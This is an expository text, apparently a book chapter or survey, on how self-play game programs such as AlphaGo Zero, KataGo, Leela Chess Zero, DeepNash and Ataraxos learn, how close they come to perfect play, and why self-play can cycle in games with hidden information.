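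In *On Reinforcement Learning for Turn-based Zero-sum Markov Games*, Shah, Somani and colleagues (2020) proved that a loop modelled on AlphaGo Zero approaches equilibrium values with a much simpler learner in place of the deep network, one that predicts from the most similar positions it has seen. The number of steps grows roughly as (1/ε)^(d+4), where ε is the permitted error and d is how many numbers describe a position. If d were 361, one for each point on a Go board, halving the error would take about 10^110 times as many steps. The proof supports the logic of the loop but can't explain why it works so quickly in Go. That speed seems to depend on deep networks finding patterns that hold across many positions, though this is an observation that the proof doesn't cover. AlphaGo Zero's training was smooth, without the oscillations that earlier work had led Silver and colleagues to expect.

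### One result for 200 moves

With only one result for a game of 200 moves, averaging over many games can still separate good moves from bad ones, but slowly.

Suppose that one move wins 52% of games and another wins 50%. Over n games with each move, chance alone typically shifts the difference between their win rates by about 0.71/√n, its standard error. For a true difference of d to be twice that size, we need

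n ≈ 2 / d²

games with each move. At that point, the better move has the better record about 98% of the time.

| True difference in win probability | Games needed with each move |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 200 |
| 2 percentage points | 5,000 |
| 1 percentage point | 20,000 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 2,000,000 |

With 100 games each, the 52% move would be ahead only about 60% of the time. The better move was much easier to identify in the counter game, where the two opening moves won 75% and 37.5% of games, and a dozen games with each would have been enough.

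AlphaGo Zero adopted a new network only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the old one. The standard error over 400 games is 2.5 percentage points, so a network that was no better than the old one would pass only about 2% of the time.

A plain tally also requires the same position to come up thousands of times, and most Go positions after the opening never recur. The network pools results across similar positions, because changing its weights after one game also changes its forecasts for positions like those in the game. Even so, 200 positions from one game share a single result, so they are far from 200 independent observations. Anthony and colleagues found that training a value network without severe overfitting required more than 100,000 independent samples. Generating that many games between experts would have taken too much computation, so they used games between apprentices,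 which took less.

Self-play keeps the results informative by matching players of equal strength. A win or loss between equal players carries one bit of information, the most a two-way result can carry. If one side wins 99% of the time, the average drops to about 0.08 bits.

### Why the search's move shares teach more

Without draws, each game's z carries at most one bit, so the results of the 4.9 million games in AlphaGo Zero's first run carried at most 4.9 million bits, or about 600 kilobytes. The search's recommendation π can carry much more. Go has up to 362 possible moves, counting the pass, so naming one takes up to 8.5 bits, or up to 1,700 bits over 200 positions. This doesn't count what π shows about the second-best and third-best moves. The real figure is lower, because a trained network already predicts much of what the search will choose.

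The move shares also apply to one particular position, whereas z is affected by every later blunder by either side. In the ten-simulation example, moves A and B had values of −0.2 and +0.4, which correspond to win probabilities of 40% and 70%. Confirming that difference from game results would take about 20 complete games with each move. The search shifted most of its visits to B after ten evaluations because v already summarised the results of many earlier games.

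Anthony and colleagues trained one network on the search's chosen move and another on the share of visits the search gave each move. The two networks predicted the chosen move about equally well, with errors of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the one trained on visit shares was stronger by 50 ± 13 Elo points. Its training penalised it less for confusing two nearly equal moves than for missing a clearly better one.

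However, π is only as reliable as the value estimates used in the search. If v misjudges a whole class of positions, the search can give a wrong move a high probability, and training will copy the mistake. The correction has to come from results decided by the rules, either at finished positions the search reaches or at the end of the actual game (z).

### KataGo's denser targets

Wu (2019) notes in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that AlphaZero's value training gets "only one noisy binary result per entire game". A Go result combines many smaller results, because each point on the board ends up belonging to one side and the totals decide the winner. KataGo's network therefore also predicts who will own each point and the final score, and extra loss terms penalise errors in these predictions.

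Suppose Black loses because a group in one corner dies. The result z alone does not show which part of the board the network misjudged. The ownership target shows large errors in that corner and small ones elsewhere, so training corrects the relevant forecast after fewer games. Wu suggests the same approach for any outcome built from smaller events.

KataGo also varies how long it searches. The network benefits from many quick games when learning to predict results, but it needs deep searches to learn moves, because a shallow search rarely departs from the network's first choice. At the start of its main run, KataGo gave a random quarter of turns a full search of 600 simulations and the rest a quick search of 100. Only the full searches became training data. The average was 225 simulations per turn, so the same amount of searching produced about 2.7 times as many games as 600 simulations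 on every turn would have.

KataGo also gives each explored move a minimum number of visits, so that one bad first evaluation doesn't rule it out. If the move still looks bad, the program removes those extra visits from the policy target π before training, so the network doesn't learn to play it.

Wu measured each technique by leaving it out of a two-day training run and estimating how much more training the program then needed to reach the same rating:

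| Technique left out | Training needed |
|---|---|
| Ownership and score targets | 1.65 times |
| Board-wide summaries inside the network | 1.60 times |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1.55 times |
| Mixing full and quick searches | 1.37 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 times |
| Minimum visits, later removed from π | 1.25 times |

The ownership and score targets saved the most, about 39% of the computation. The six factors multiply to a speed-up of about 9. KataGo's full advantage was larger. It surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero for Go, after about 1.4 years of computing on a single graphics chip, compared with 74 years for ELF. Wu suspects that some techniques help more in longer runs, and attributes part of the remaining difference to engineering. He lacked the resources to rerun ELF or AlphaZero for an exact comparison.

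### Gumbel AlphaZero: improvement from a few simulations

AlphaZero's search can make the policy worse when it runs fewer simulations than there are moves. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three moves. The network assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their true values are 0, 0 and 1. Picking a move at random according to those probabilities earns 0.2 on average. A search that uses two simulations to try the two most likely moves, then plays the better one, earns 0.

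Their solution, Gumbel AlphaZero, picks which moves to examine by a weighted lottery. It gives each move a random number g(a), drawn from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, and adds the logarithm of the move's probability:

ticket(a) = g(a) + ln p(a)

Each move a has probability p(a) of getting the highest ticket, so playing the move with the highest ticket is the same as sampling a move from the raw network. The program instead examines the n moves with the highest tickets, finds their values q(a), and plays the one with the highest ticket(a) + σ(q(a)), where σ is any function that rises with q.

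This guarantees improvement on average if the values are correct. Without the value term, the program would play the move with the highest ticket. It switches to another move only when that move's higher q outweighs its lower ticket. Every switch is therefore an improvement, and otherwise the program keeps the network's own choice. In the three-move example, a lottery for two moves includes the third move 48.6% of the time. If σ gives enough weight to the values, the program then earns 0.486 on average, compared with 0.2 for the raw network.

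In a real search the values are estimates, so promising moves need repeated visits. With 200 simulations and 16 candidates, the program divides the simulations equally among four stages and drops half the remaining candidates after each. The 16 candidates get about three visits each in the first stage, and the last two get 25 each in the final stage.

Danihelka and colleagues also changed the training target. In the earlier ten-simulation example, the search never visited move C, so its share of π was 0 and training lowered its probability. Gumbel AlphaZero instead assigns an unvisited move the estimated average value of the current policy. It then raises the probabilities of moves that look better than average and lowers those that look worse, so a move isn't penalized just because the search didn't visit it.

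Most of the tests used MuZero, the version that learns without being given the rules. On a 9-by-9 Go board, ordinary MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with two. With 400 simulations, the Gumbel version matched or exceeded ordinary MuZero in full-size Go and was about equal in chess. The improvement guarantee therefore matters most when there are few simulations.

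### Learning without a search

Ota and colleagues removed the search from training altogether. Their network predicts a value q(a) for every move, and a formula turns these values and the old probabilities into a new policy:

new p(a) is proportional to exp[(q(a) + β ln p(a)) / (α + β)]

Here α, which was a discount factor earlier, keeps some probability on several moves, and β keeps the new policy close to the old one. With the paper's settings of α = 0.03 and β = 0.1, the probabilities of the three moves in the ten-simulation example would change from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.02, 0.96 and 0.02.

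Averaged over five smaller board games, this method reached a 50% win rate against fixed opponents after 75 million simulated moves, compared with 300 million for Gumbel AlphaZero. So the loop needs some way to improve on the current policy, but it doesn't have to be a tree search. In full-size Go, the method learned about as efficiently as AlphaZero, and Ota and colleagues caution that tree search may still work better when computing power is plentiful.

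Their experiments also confirm that final results are noisy. They trained the value forecasts on a blend of the final result z and the network's later forecasts, much as TD-Gammon did. Using z alone made learning worse, especially in Hex and 9-by-9 Go. Removing the α term hurt learning more. Without it, the win rate in a small version of shogi rose to 75% and then fell as the policy became almost completely predictable.

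### What winning leaves out

A half-point win and a fifty-point win both count as +1. A program trained on the game result z should therefore choose a move that wins by half a point 99% of the time over one that wins by forty points 98% of the time. That is sensible in a match but less useful to a student who wants to know which move gains the most points. Once a game is safely won, z doesn't distinguish a tidy move from a careless one if both still win. KataGo's score forecasts recover some of this missing information.

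The result z also doesn't reward moves that people find natural or can explain. AlphaGo Zero did rediscover corner sequences that human professionals use, and 47 hours into its three-day run, the sequence it played most often was a common one. It later switched to a new variation.

Self-play also trains the network mainly on positions that its own players reach. Temperature and noise widen the range, but a type of position can stay rare if both sides consistently avoid it. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) cites work by Trudeau and Bowling showing that starting every game from the opening position can leave important later positions with too little training. Scherrer's error bounds also depend on how well training covers the positions that matter, and can become infinite when it misses some of them. The network has to extrapolate in these positions, and a good record against itself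 is little evidence that it does so correctly. KataGo's later networks trained for more than 15,000 GPU-days, but the attackers in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) still found ways to beat KataGo.

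## How close to perfect play do self-taught programs come?

Like AlphaZero's match results, a rating compares a program only with its opponents. On the Elo scale, a player rated d points above an opponent should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. Only the difference d appears in the formula. Adding 1,000 to every rating would change no prediction, and no number on the scale marks perfect play. The scales also start in different places. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection*, tested a Leela Chess Zero network rated 3,062, and Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, tested a KataGo network rated 13,489. That doesn't mean KataGo is closer to perfect Go than Leela is to perfect chess.

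A program with a good record can still make many mistakes. In 2002, researchers solved Awari, an old African game in which players sow seeds around a board. They then checked two of the top programs, which people had assumed were almost perfect. Husna and Müller recount that the programs chose a correct move in only 82% and 87% of cases.

Chess and Go have not been solved, but we can tell that the best programs still make mistakes. Two perfect players would reach the same result every time from the starting position. Haque and colleagues point out that the programs' games against themselves end in different ways, so some of those games must contain errors. The top chess programs also keep getting stronger each season, and *Diversifying AI* (2023) concludes from this that nobody can be sure they are near optimal play. Neither argument gives the size of the gap. Measuring it requires games,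 or parts of games, that have been solved.

### Connect Four and Chomp

The most direct test is *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, in which Kong, Ram and Yu trained small AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and Chomp and compared their moves with an exact solver's. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows and try to line up four.

Chomp starts with a rectangle of squares. Players take turns picking a square and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. The top-left square is poisoned, and whoever takes it loses.

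The first player can win on any board with more than one square. Suppose that taking only the bottom-right square were a losing first move. The second player would then have a winning reply. But that reply, played as the first move, would also remove the bottom-right square, so the first player could have opened with it and reached the same position. This argument proves that a winning first move exists but doesn't show which move it is.

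The winning strategy in Chomp is easy to find on a square board. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves a single row and a single column of equal length, and then answers each move in one with the same move in the other. With two rows, the first player takes the bottom-right square and then always leaves the top row one square longer than the bottom. Nobody has found a comparably short rule for a 9-by-10 board.

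The solver works backwards and gives each position a Grundy number, the smallest whole number, from 0 up, that doesn't belong to any position one move away. A position numbered 0 is lost for the player to move. From a winning position, the only correct moves are those that leave the opponent in a position numbered 0. There are often very few such moves, and a move that leaves a slightly different shape loses.

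In sample games on 9-by-9 and 10-by-10 boards, the ordinary program found a correct move every time it had a winning position. It did much worse on rectangular boards. The table shows how often moves matched the solver's in 60 full games of self-play and in positions reached by random moves. For Chomp, the full-game figures count only turns on which the player could force a win.

| | Ordinary program, full games | Solver-trained, full games | Ordinary program, random positions | Solver-trained, random positions |
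|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 84.9% | 58.9% | 76.8% |
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | 60.9% | 94.8% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | 47.4% | 100% | 40.0% | 82.9% |

The ordinary program made at least one mistake in every game of Connect Four and rectangular Chomp. In Chomp, it got the first move wrong in all 60 games on both boards. Its play became reliably correct only near the end, when few squares remained.

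Self-play gave the program little reason to correct its opening. A wrong first move in Chomp gives the second player a winning position, but the second player is the same network and usually misses the winning reply, so the result depends on later mistakes. Kong, Ram and Yu found that in Connect Four, players won from 14.4% of the positions that the solver had marked as lost for them. Training would label each of these positions z = +1 when the correct label is −1. In Chomp the share was only 3% to 4%, so these false labels are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

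The solver-trained version had the same network design, search and game results, but its loss had an extra term that pushed the network's move probabilities towards the solver's best moves. This term brought a large improvement in Chomp, so the network could evidently learn far more of the correct play than it had from self-play. Kong, Ram and Yu suspect that the ordinary training signal was too weak, but they didn't vary the network or the amount of search to rule out other causes. Showing the network the last three boards instead of one didn't help.

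On the 10-by-11 board, the solver-trained program played all 60 full games perfectly but made mistakes in 6 of 35 random positions. Most positions never arise in perfect play from the start.

These numbers are rough because each comes from three training runs, and the random tests used only 34 to 56 positions. A score of 50% could easily be off by ten points or more. The Connect Four solver also gives higher scores to quicker wins and slower defeats, so some mismatches there may be moves that didn't change the result. A small program trained for a study may also be much further from perfect play than DeepMind's programs were.

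### Nim, where the rule is simple

Self-play also struggles with Nim, whose rule for perfect play fits in a sentence, so the lack of a known rule may not explain the program's trouble with Chomp. Nim starts with several heaps of counters. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

A player can find the right move by writing the heap sizes in binary. Heaps of 3, 4 and 5 become 011, 100 and 101. The player to move is in a losing position if every column contains an even number of ones. Here the middle column contains a single one, so the position is winning, and the right move is to take two counters from the heap of three. That leaves 001, 100 and 101, with two, zero and two ones in the columns.

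Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim. It did well on very small boards but could only handle fewer than 10 heaps. They had expected the method to handle more than 50. On larger boards, the network was often no better than guessing at choosing moves or predicting the winner. Adjusting the training settings made little difference.

Zhou and Riis think self-taught programs struggle with Nim because neural networks have difficulty learning parity, meaning whether a count is odd or even. In chess or Go, a half-covered board usually still gives some idea of who is ahead, but in Nim, they say, covering even a small part of the position can remove all the evidence. A network that is partly right about Nim is therefore hardly rewarded for it, and the search has nothing to improve on until the game is nearly over. Wrong labels make this worse. In earlier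 experiments by the same researchers, a modest share of wrong labels could leave a network doing no better than guessing at parity, and self-play produces such labels whenever a player wins from a lost position.

Nim and Chomp are impartial games, in which both players always have the same moves. By a theorem from the 1930s, every position in such a game is equivalent to a single Nim heap whose size is the position's Grundy number. In chess and Go, each side has its own pieces, and a rough judgement is very useful. Zhou and Riis found chess positions in which Leela had trouble for reasons related to parity, but failure at Nim is weak evidence about chess as a whole.

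A program is called a champion if it wins from the normal starting position, and an expert if it finds the right move in any position. The solver-trained Chomp program seems to be a champion on the 10-by-11 board but not yet an expert.

### Leela Chess Zero against the endgame tables

Haque and colleagues checked Leela against the tables of solved chess endings in nine types of ending with three or four pieces, using every position in which a wrong move could throw away a win or a draw. They compared a strong network with a very early one that had received only 60 updates since it played at random. For the six four-piece endings, which contain about 20.6 million positions, their counts add up to these error rates:

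| | Network alone | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Early network | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Strong network | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

With search, the strong network made 714 mistakes, or about one in 29,000 positions. It made none in the three-piece endings. This is far better than any result in the Chomp tests, and both training and search contributed to it.

The remaining errors show how the search can fail. In one position, a pawn move won and a king move only drew. The network gave the pawn move a slightly higher prior, but overrated the position after the king move. Because the search relied on those values, it chose the king move with up to 1,600 simulations, and switched permanently to the pawn move at about 2,700. In another position, it needed about 12,000 simulations to settle on the right move. AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move in training, so mistakes like these could have entered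 its training targets.

Haque and colleagues counted a move as a mistake only if it changed the result under perfect play. By this measure, a program could shuffle its pieces in a won position, never give checkmate, and still make no mistakes. They left this problem for later work.

Adding pieces makes the task harder. In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) sampled 1% of the positions in six five-piece endings. Leela's network, without search and at a setting of about 2,850 Elo, made a mistake in roughly 1.7% of them. In the hardest of the six, where White has a bishop and knight against a pawn, the rate was about 3.4%. Husna and Müller note that some five-piece endings were far too hard for even the strongest network with a deep search.

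A full chess game starts with 32 pieces, so good play in the endings doesn't show how often a program errs in the middle of a game. Single positions can still show that large errors happen. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a famous puzzle in which White can force checkmate by starting with a knight check. Leela examined 60 million positions and didn't find it. Its network gave the check a prior of 7.4% and another move 15.8%, and the search spent 92.5% of its effort on the other move. Leela has improved since then, but any search that concentrates on promising moves can miss a winning move this way.

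### KataGo against an exact Go solver

Go has no such tables, but some late positions split into small fights that don't affect each other, so a solver can work out each one exactly and combine the answers. Husna and Müller gave KataGo 22 problems of this type from a book on the mathematics of Go. White moves first in each and wins by half a point with perfect play.

KataGo's strong network chose a correct move in 58% of the problems without search and 74% with 100 visits. As the researchers doubled the search ten times, up to 102,400 visits, the success rate rose at first and then fell. In one problem with a single winning move, KataGo never found it, and by 25,600 visits it was spending almost all its search on a losing move. KataGo also played against the solver from 126 easier positions that it should win, and it kept the win in 90.8% of them.

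The problems are artificial, and the smallest mistake decides the result. KataGo could lose half a point in an ending like this and still win nearly all its real games, because it is usually far ahead by then. But most of the board is settled in these positions, so one might expect strong programs to play them perfectly.

### Shin Jin-seo's match with a head start

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo two games to one. As the weaker player, he received a two-stone handicap, which meant he placed two stones on the board before KataGo's first move. In *go lives*, the game designer Frank Lantz describes two stones as roughly equal to one extra move.

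It wasn't obvious that the handicap would stay the same. The Korean business paper Edaily, in *두 점 먼저 놓고도 못 넘은 AI의 벽* (2026), described the match as one of a traditional kind in which the handicap changes with the results. Reports of each game show that it didn't change:

| Game | Head start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 17 | two stones | KataGo won by resignation |
| July 19 | two stones | Shin won by 4.5 points |
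| July 21 | two stones | Shin won by 11.5 points |

The Yangcheng Evening News, a Chinese newspaper, reported this for the first two games in *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) and *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). The Chinese news site Guancha reported it for the third in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), citing the Korean news agency Yonhap.

The time limits also favored Shin. He had five hours per game, plus 30 seconds per move once that time ran out. KataGo had to move within 20 seconds and wasn't allowed to compute during his turns. It ran on four Nvidia RTX 3090s, consumer graphics cards from 2020. More time or newer hardware would probably have made it stronger.

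Shin had a two-stone handicap, but some reports made the match sound even. The headline of PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* doesn't mention the handicap, and the article opens by saying he became the first human to defeat KataGo on July 21, though his first win came two days earlier. Cheon (2026), in the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo's *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다*, more carefully calls him the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, "albeit" with two stones. The Asia Business Daily's *Human Imagination* recounts that, outside official play, Kellin Pelrine beat a Go program in 14 of 15 games in 2023 by using strange moves that exposed a weakness in it.

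Before the match, Shin said that beating an AI without a handicap was now impossible, that a three-stone handicap would probably favor him, and that two stones seemed worth a try, according to Lee (2026) in the Korean outlet Insight's *2점 깔고 도전합니다*. He had never won with two stones in training.

The scores support him. Guancha gives his lead at the start of the third game as 18.5 points, with a 99% chance of winning. The Yangcheng Evening News puts the value of two stones at about 17 points. If 18.5 is right, then

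final margin = 18.5 − points Shin lost through mistakes + points KataGo lost through mistakes

Shin won the second game by 4.5 points, so he lost 14 more points to mistakes than KataGo did. In the third game the difference was 7 points. KataGo outplayed him in both games it lost, but not by enough to make up for the handicap.

The score shows only the difference between the points each player lost through mistakes. In the second game, Shin may have lost 14 points and KataGo none, or Shin 54 and KataGo 40. The match suggests that KataGo was about two stones stronger than the best human under these conditions, though three games are a small sample. It doesn't show how many stones a perfect player could give KataGo.

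## When does self-play fail to settle on a sound strategy?

In chess and Go, a program that beats its earlier versions has usually become a better player. In some other games, each new version can beat the one before it while the program remains as easy to beat after a million rounds as it was at the start. It never reaches a sound strategy, one with low exploitability, meaning that even the best response to it gains little.

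### Going in circles

A rock-paper-scissors learner that always switches to the best response to its own last strategy cycles from rock to paper to scissors forever. Each version always beats the previous one, but its exploitability stays at 1, compared with 0 for an even mixture of the three moves.

Over a full cycle, the learner shows each sign a third of the time, but this average matches the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors only because the payoffs are symmetric. If rock's win over scissors counts double, the best response to each sign stays the same, so the cycle still averages a third each. But the equilibrium becomes 25% rock, 50% paper and 25% scissors, and a player who always shows rock earns an average of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 per round against an opponent who plays the cycle's average.

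Fictitious play fixes this by answering the average of all past play instead of the last strategy. George Brown proposed it in 1951, and Julia Robinson proved the same year that in two-player zero-sum games the average approaches an equilibrium. In the ordinary game, a learner that starts with rock and keeps its last move in a tie plays rock once, paper three times, scissors six times, rock nine times, and so on:

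| Rounds | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.30 |
| 46 | 22% | 33% | 46% | 0.13 |
| 199 | 28% | 33% | 39% | 0.06 |
| 1,306 | 31% | 33% | 36% | 0.02 |

The learner's latest strategy is still a single sign, with an exploitability of 1, and it still cycles, in longer and longer runs. Only the average of its strategies becomes hard to exploit, and this happens slowly. The average's exploitability falls roughly as 0.8/√n after n rounds, so getting down to 0.01 takes nearly 7,000 rounds. A program that learns this way has to save its old versions and draw one at random for each game, or train a second network to imitate their average. Neural fictitious self-play, a 2016 method, does the latter.

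### Choosing which past versions to play

*Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) describes three training methods that differ mainly in the mix of past opponents the next version has to beat.

| Method | Opponents for the next version |
|---|---|
| Plain self-play | the latest version only |
| Fictitious self-play | all past versions, equally often |
| Double oracle | past versions, in equilibrium proportions |

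Double oracle treats the saved versions as the moves of a small game. It computes that game's equilibrium, trains a best response to it, and adds the response to the collection. In rock-paper-scissors, it starts with rock and adds paper. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium of the two-strategy game is to always play paper, and the method adds scissors next. With all three in the collection, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No response improves on that, so the method stops with three strategies, whereas fictitious play needs thousands of rounds.

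In a finite game with exact best responses, double oracle always ends at an equilibrium, because each round either adds a new strategy or shows that none would help. But it may first have to add a large share of all possible strategies, which is infeasible in a big game. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), introduced by Lanctot and colleagues in 2017, use the same loop but find approximate best responses by reinforcement learning. PSRO can therefore stop too early if the learner misses an improvement.

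AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the war game StarCraft II, trained in a league of agents. It began by imitating human games. Its main agents then played against themselves and past members of the league, with more games against those that tended to beat them. Main exploiters trained only to beat the current main agents, even with tricks that would fail against anyone else, while league exploiters looked for strategies that beat the whole league. Saved copies of the exploiters joined the pool of opponents, so the main agents had to learn to counter them. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of ranked human players. But no theorem guarantees that such a league reaches an equilibrium, and the main agents get practice only at defending the weaknesses that the exploiters find.

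### A new exploiter in the fighting games

*FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested these methods on arcade fighting games such as Street Fighter II, in which the agents saw images of the screen. The methods included PSRO and a small version of AlphaStar's league, which had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each side of the screen.

After comparing the agents with each other, they ran a harsher test in which they froze each finished agent and trained a new exploiter solely to beat it. The exploiters beat every method tested.

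An exploiter's average score is a lower bound on exploitability, because the true best response does at least as well. In an even game without draws, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, an exploiter that wins a share w of its games averages 2w − 1, so a 75% win rate would show an exploitability of at least 0.5. We learn much less when an exploiter loses, since a better one might win. The results of adversaries trained against Go programs also give lower bounds on those programs' exploitability.

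Leagues may still be useful despite this result. Li and colleagues attribute the difficulty to learning from images, the many possible strategies and the lack of human games to start from, whereas AlphaStar did have human games. But an agent that does well against its whole training pool can still lose to an opponent it first meets after training.

### Why hidden cards force players to randomize

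In chess, each position has one correct value, which a player can find by working backwards from the end of the game. This approach fails when players can't see everything, as a small betting game shows.

Each player puts one chip in the pot. The first player looks at their card, which is equally likely to be strong or weak. The second player's card ranks between the two. The first player can bet one more chip or check, in which case the higher card takes the pot. After a bet, the second player can fold and lose one chip, or call and either win or lose two chips.

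The first player always bets with the strong card, so they only have to decide how often to bluff with the weak one. The second player should call if the chance that a bet is a bluff is above 1/4, because at exactly 1/4 calling loses 2 × 3/4 − 2 × 1/4 = 1 chip on average, the same as folding.

| How often the first player bluffs with the weak card | Chance that a bet is a bluff | Best reply to a bet | First player's average |
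|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | fold | 0 |
| One time in three | 1/4 | either | +1/3 chip |
| Always | 1/2 | call | 0 |

At equilibrium, the first player bluffs a third of the time and the second player calls two thirds of the time. Never bluffing and always bluffing each have an exploitability of 1/3 of a chip. Any fixed rule for playing the weak card gives the second player information, so the first player has to randomize.

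In every row, the second player holds the same card and faces the same bet, but the value of calling ranges from −2 chips to 0, depending on how the first player would have played a card they may not hold. A search like AlphaZero's can't assign that situation a single value, because the value changes with the policy. In *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, Zewe (2026) explains how this affects bluffing: the more a player bluffs, the more the opponent expects it, and the less each bluff is worth.

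### Regret minimization in poker

Poker programs solved this problem first, mostly with methods based on regret. A move's regret is how much more it would have scored than the moves the player actually made, added up over past rounds. Suppose a player shows rock and loses to paper. Paper would have drawn, so its regret is 1, and scissors would have won, so its regret is 2. Under a rule called regret matching, the player next chooses paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. If both players in a zero-sum game follow such a rule, their average strategies approach an equilibrium.

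Counterfactual regret minimization, from 2007, keeps a separate tally at each decision a player can face. Poker programs combined it with search and beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017. Those searches have to consider every hand a player might hold. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is practical in hold'em, which has 1,326 possible hands. In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10^33 possible ways.

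Search can still work in some games with more hidden information than poker. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) built Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board.

### Damping the cycle

Fictitious play and regret minimization make the average strategy safe, but the latest strategy may keep changing. Another approach slows these changes so that the latest strategy itself settles. It lowers the learner's payoff when it strays from a reference strategy, which researchers call a magnet.

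In rock-paper-scissors with the even mixture as the magnet, the best penalized answer gives each sign a share proportional to

exp(payoff / η)

where payoff is the sign's average result against the learner's last strategy, and η is the strength of the penalty. With η = 1, a learner that starts from "always rock" moves to 24% rock, 67% paper and 9% scissors instead of jumping to paper alone. Its exploitability falls from 1 to 0.42, and over the next three rounds to 0.19, 0.15 and 0.09. This is the learner's current strategy, with no averaging.

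The penalty also changes the strategy the learner settles on. If rock's win over scissors counts double, the true equilibrium is 25% rock, 50% paper and 25% scissors, but the penalized equilibrium at η = 1 is 37%, 39% and 24%, and a best response earns 0.13 against it. Lowering η brings the penalized equilibrium closer to the true one, but the steps have to shrink too. Below about 0.58, these full-sized steps overshoot even in the ordinary game, and the learner never settles on the mixture.

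DeepNash, the Stratego program that DeepMind presented in 2022, moves the magnet instead. As *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) gives the method, each player's reward r becomes

r − η ln[π(a) / m(a)] + η ln[π′(b) / m′(b)]

Here π(a) is the probability the player gave its own move a, m(a) is the probability the magnet gives that move, and π′(b) and m′(b) are the same quantities for the opponent's move b. The plus sign keeps the game zero-sum, because one player's penalty is the other's bonus. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* describes the loop: add the penalty, learn until play settles in the altered game, make the result the new magnet, and repeat.

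Methods of this kind converge to an equilibrium if the magnet slowly follows the learned strategy or if η gradually falls. This guarantee covers strategies written as plans for the whole game, whereas a neural network gives separate probabilities at each decision. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* calls the strong results surprising when strategies take this second form.

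The choice of magnet, the policy the learner is pulled towards, can also determine whether it finds the equilibrium. *EMAgnet* (2026) uses a version of rock-paper-scissors in which an agent must steer through a small maze to play rock, paper or scissors, and forfeits if it fails. Pulling the agent towards random behavior made it fail the maze. By the time the pull was weak enough for it to get through, it had stopped exploring and missed the equilibrium. When the magnet was a running average of the agent's own past policies, it pulled the agent towards actions that had already worked, and the agent reached the equilibrium.

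### DeepNash at Stratego

In Stratego, players move one piece at a time and win by capturing the enemy flag. Each piece's type is hidden from the opponent until it fights. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) estimates that the game has about 10^535 possible states, and Google DeepMind (2022) judged that tree search could not scale to it. Its Stratego program, DeepNash, therefore chose moves directly from a neural network, without search.

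DeepNash won 42 of its 50 counted games on Gravon, an online Stratego site, and reached an all-time top-three ranking there. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), co-author Vincent de Boer, a former world champion, said he would expect it to do very well at a world championship.

Sokota and colleagues, who built a rival program, give reasons to discount the ranking. Most strong players had left Gravon by then, and its final list for 2022 has only 25 names. The opponents also didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness and use it repeatedly. In demonstration games at the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 and lost 9, but most of the highest-ranked players who faced it won.

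### How Ataraxos learns

The rival program, Ataraxos, has one network that arranges the 40 pieces and another that moves them. Both learn from scratch through self-play. The learning rule estimates how much better or worse each decision turned out than expected, then makes the better ones more likely. This is a policy-gradient method, like the one that trained AlphaGo's policy network on its own games.

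The timing of the damping keeps the program from cycling. Early in training, the penalty that pulls the policy toward the magnet is strong and the updates are large, then both shrink together. The magnet for the move network picks a movable piece at random, then a random legal move for that piece. A further penalty keeps each update close to the policy that generated the games. When Sokota and colleagues reduced the magnet's pull too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but its play became too predictable, which stopped it learning and often made it easy to exploit. The program stayed weak when they reduced the pull too cautiously.

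The move network trains only on the decisions whose results differed most from expectation. This made each round of training about 2.5 times as fast. The program also learned more from each game and ended up stronger, but Sokota and colleagues have no explanation for those two gains.

### Guessing the hidden pieces and searching

After self-play, Ataraxos trains a third network, called a belief network, to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. The correct answers for training come from the self-play games, since the simulator tracks every piece. Given what one player can see, the network predicts the hidden types one square at a time, basing each prediction partly on the previous ones. Running it repeatedly produces different complete arrangements, with more likely ones appearing more often.

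Before each move in the match against its strongest human opponent, the program sampled arrangements of this kind and tried each candidate move in them. The move network then played both sides for 40 moves, and a value forecast scored the resulting position. A search with 1,000 of these playouts took about 1.26 seconds on one Nvidia H100 chip.

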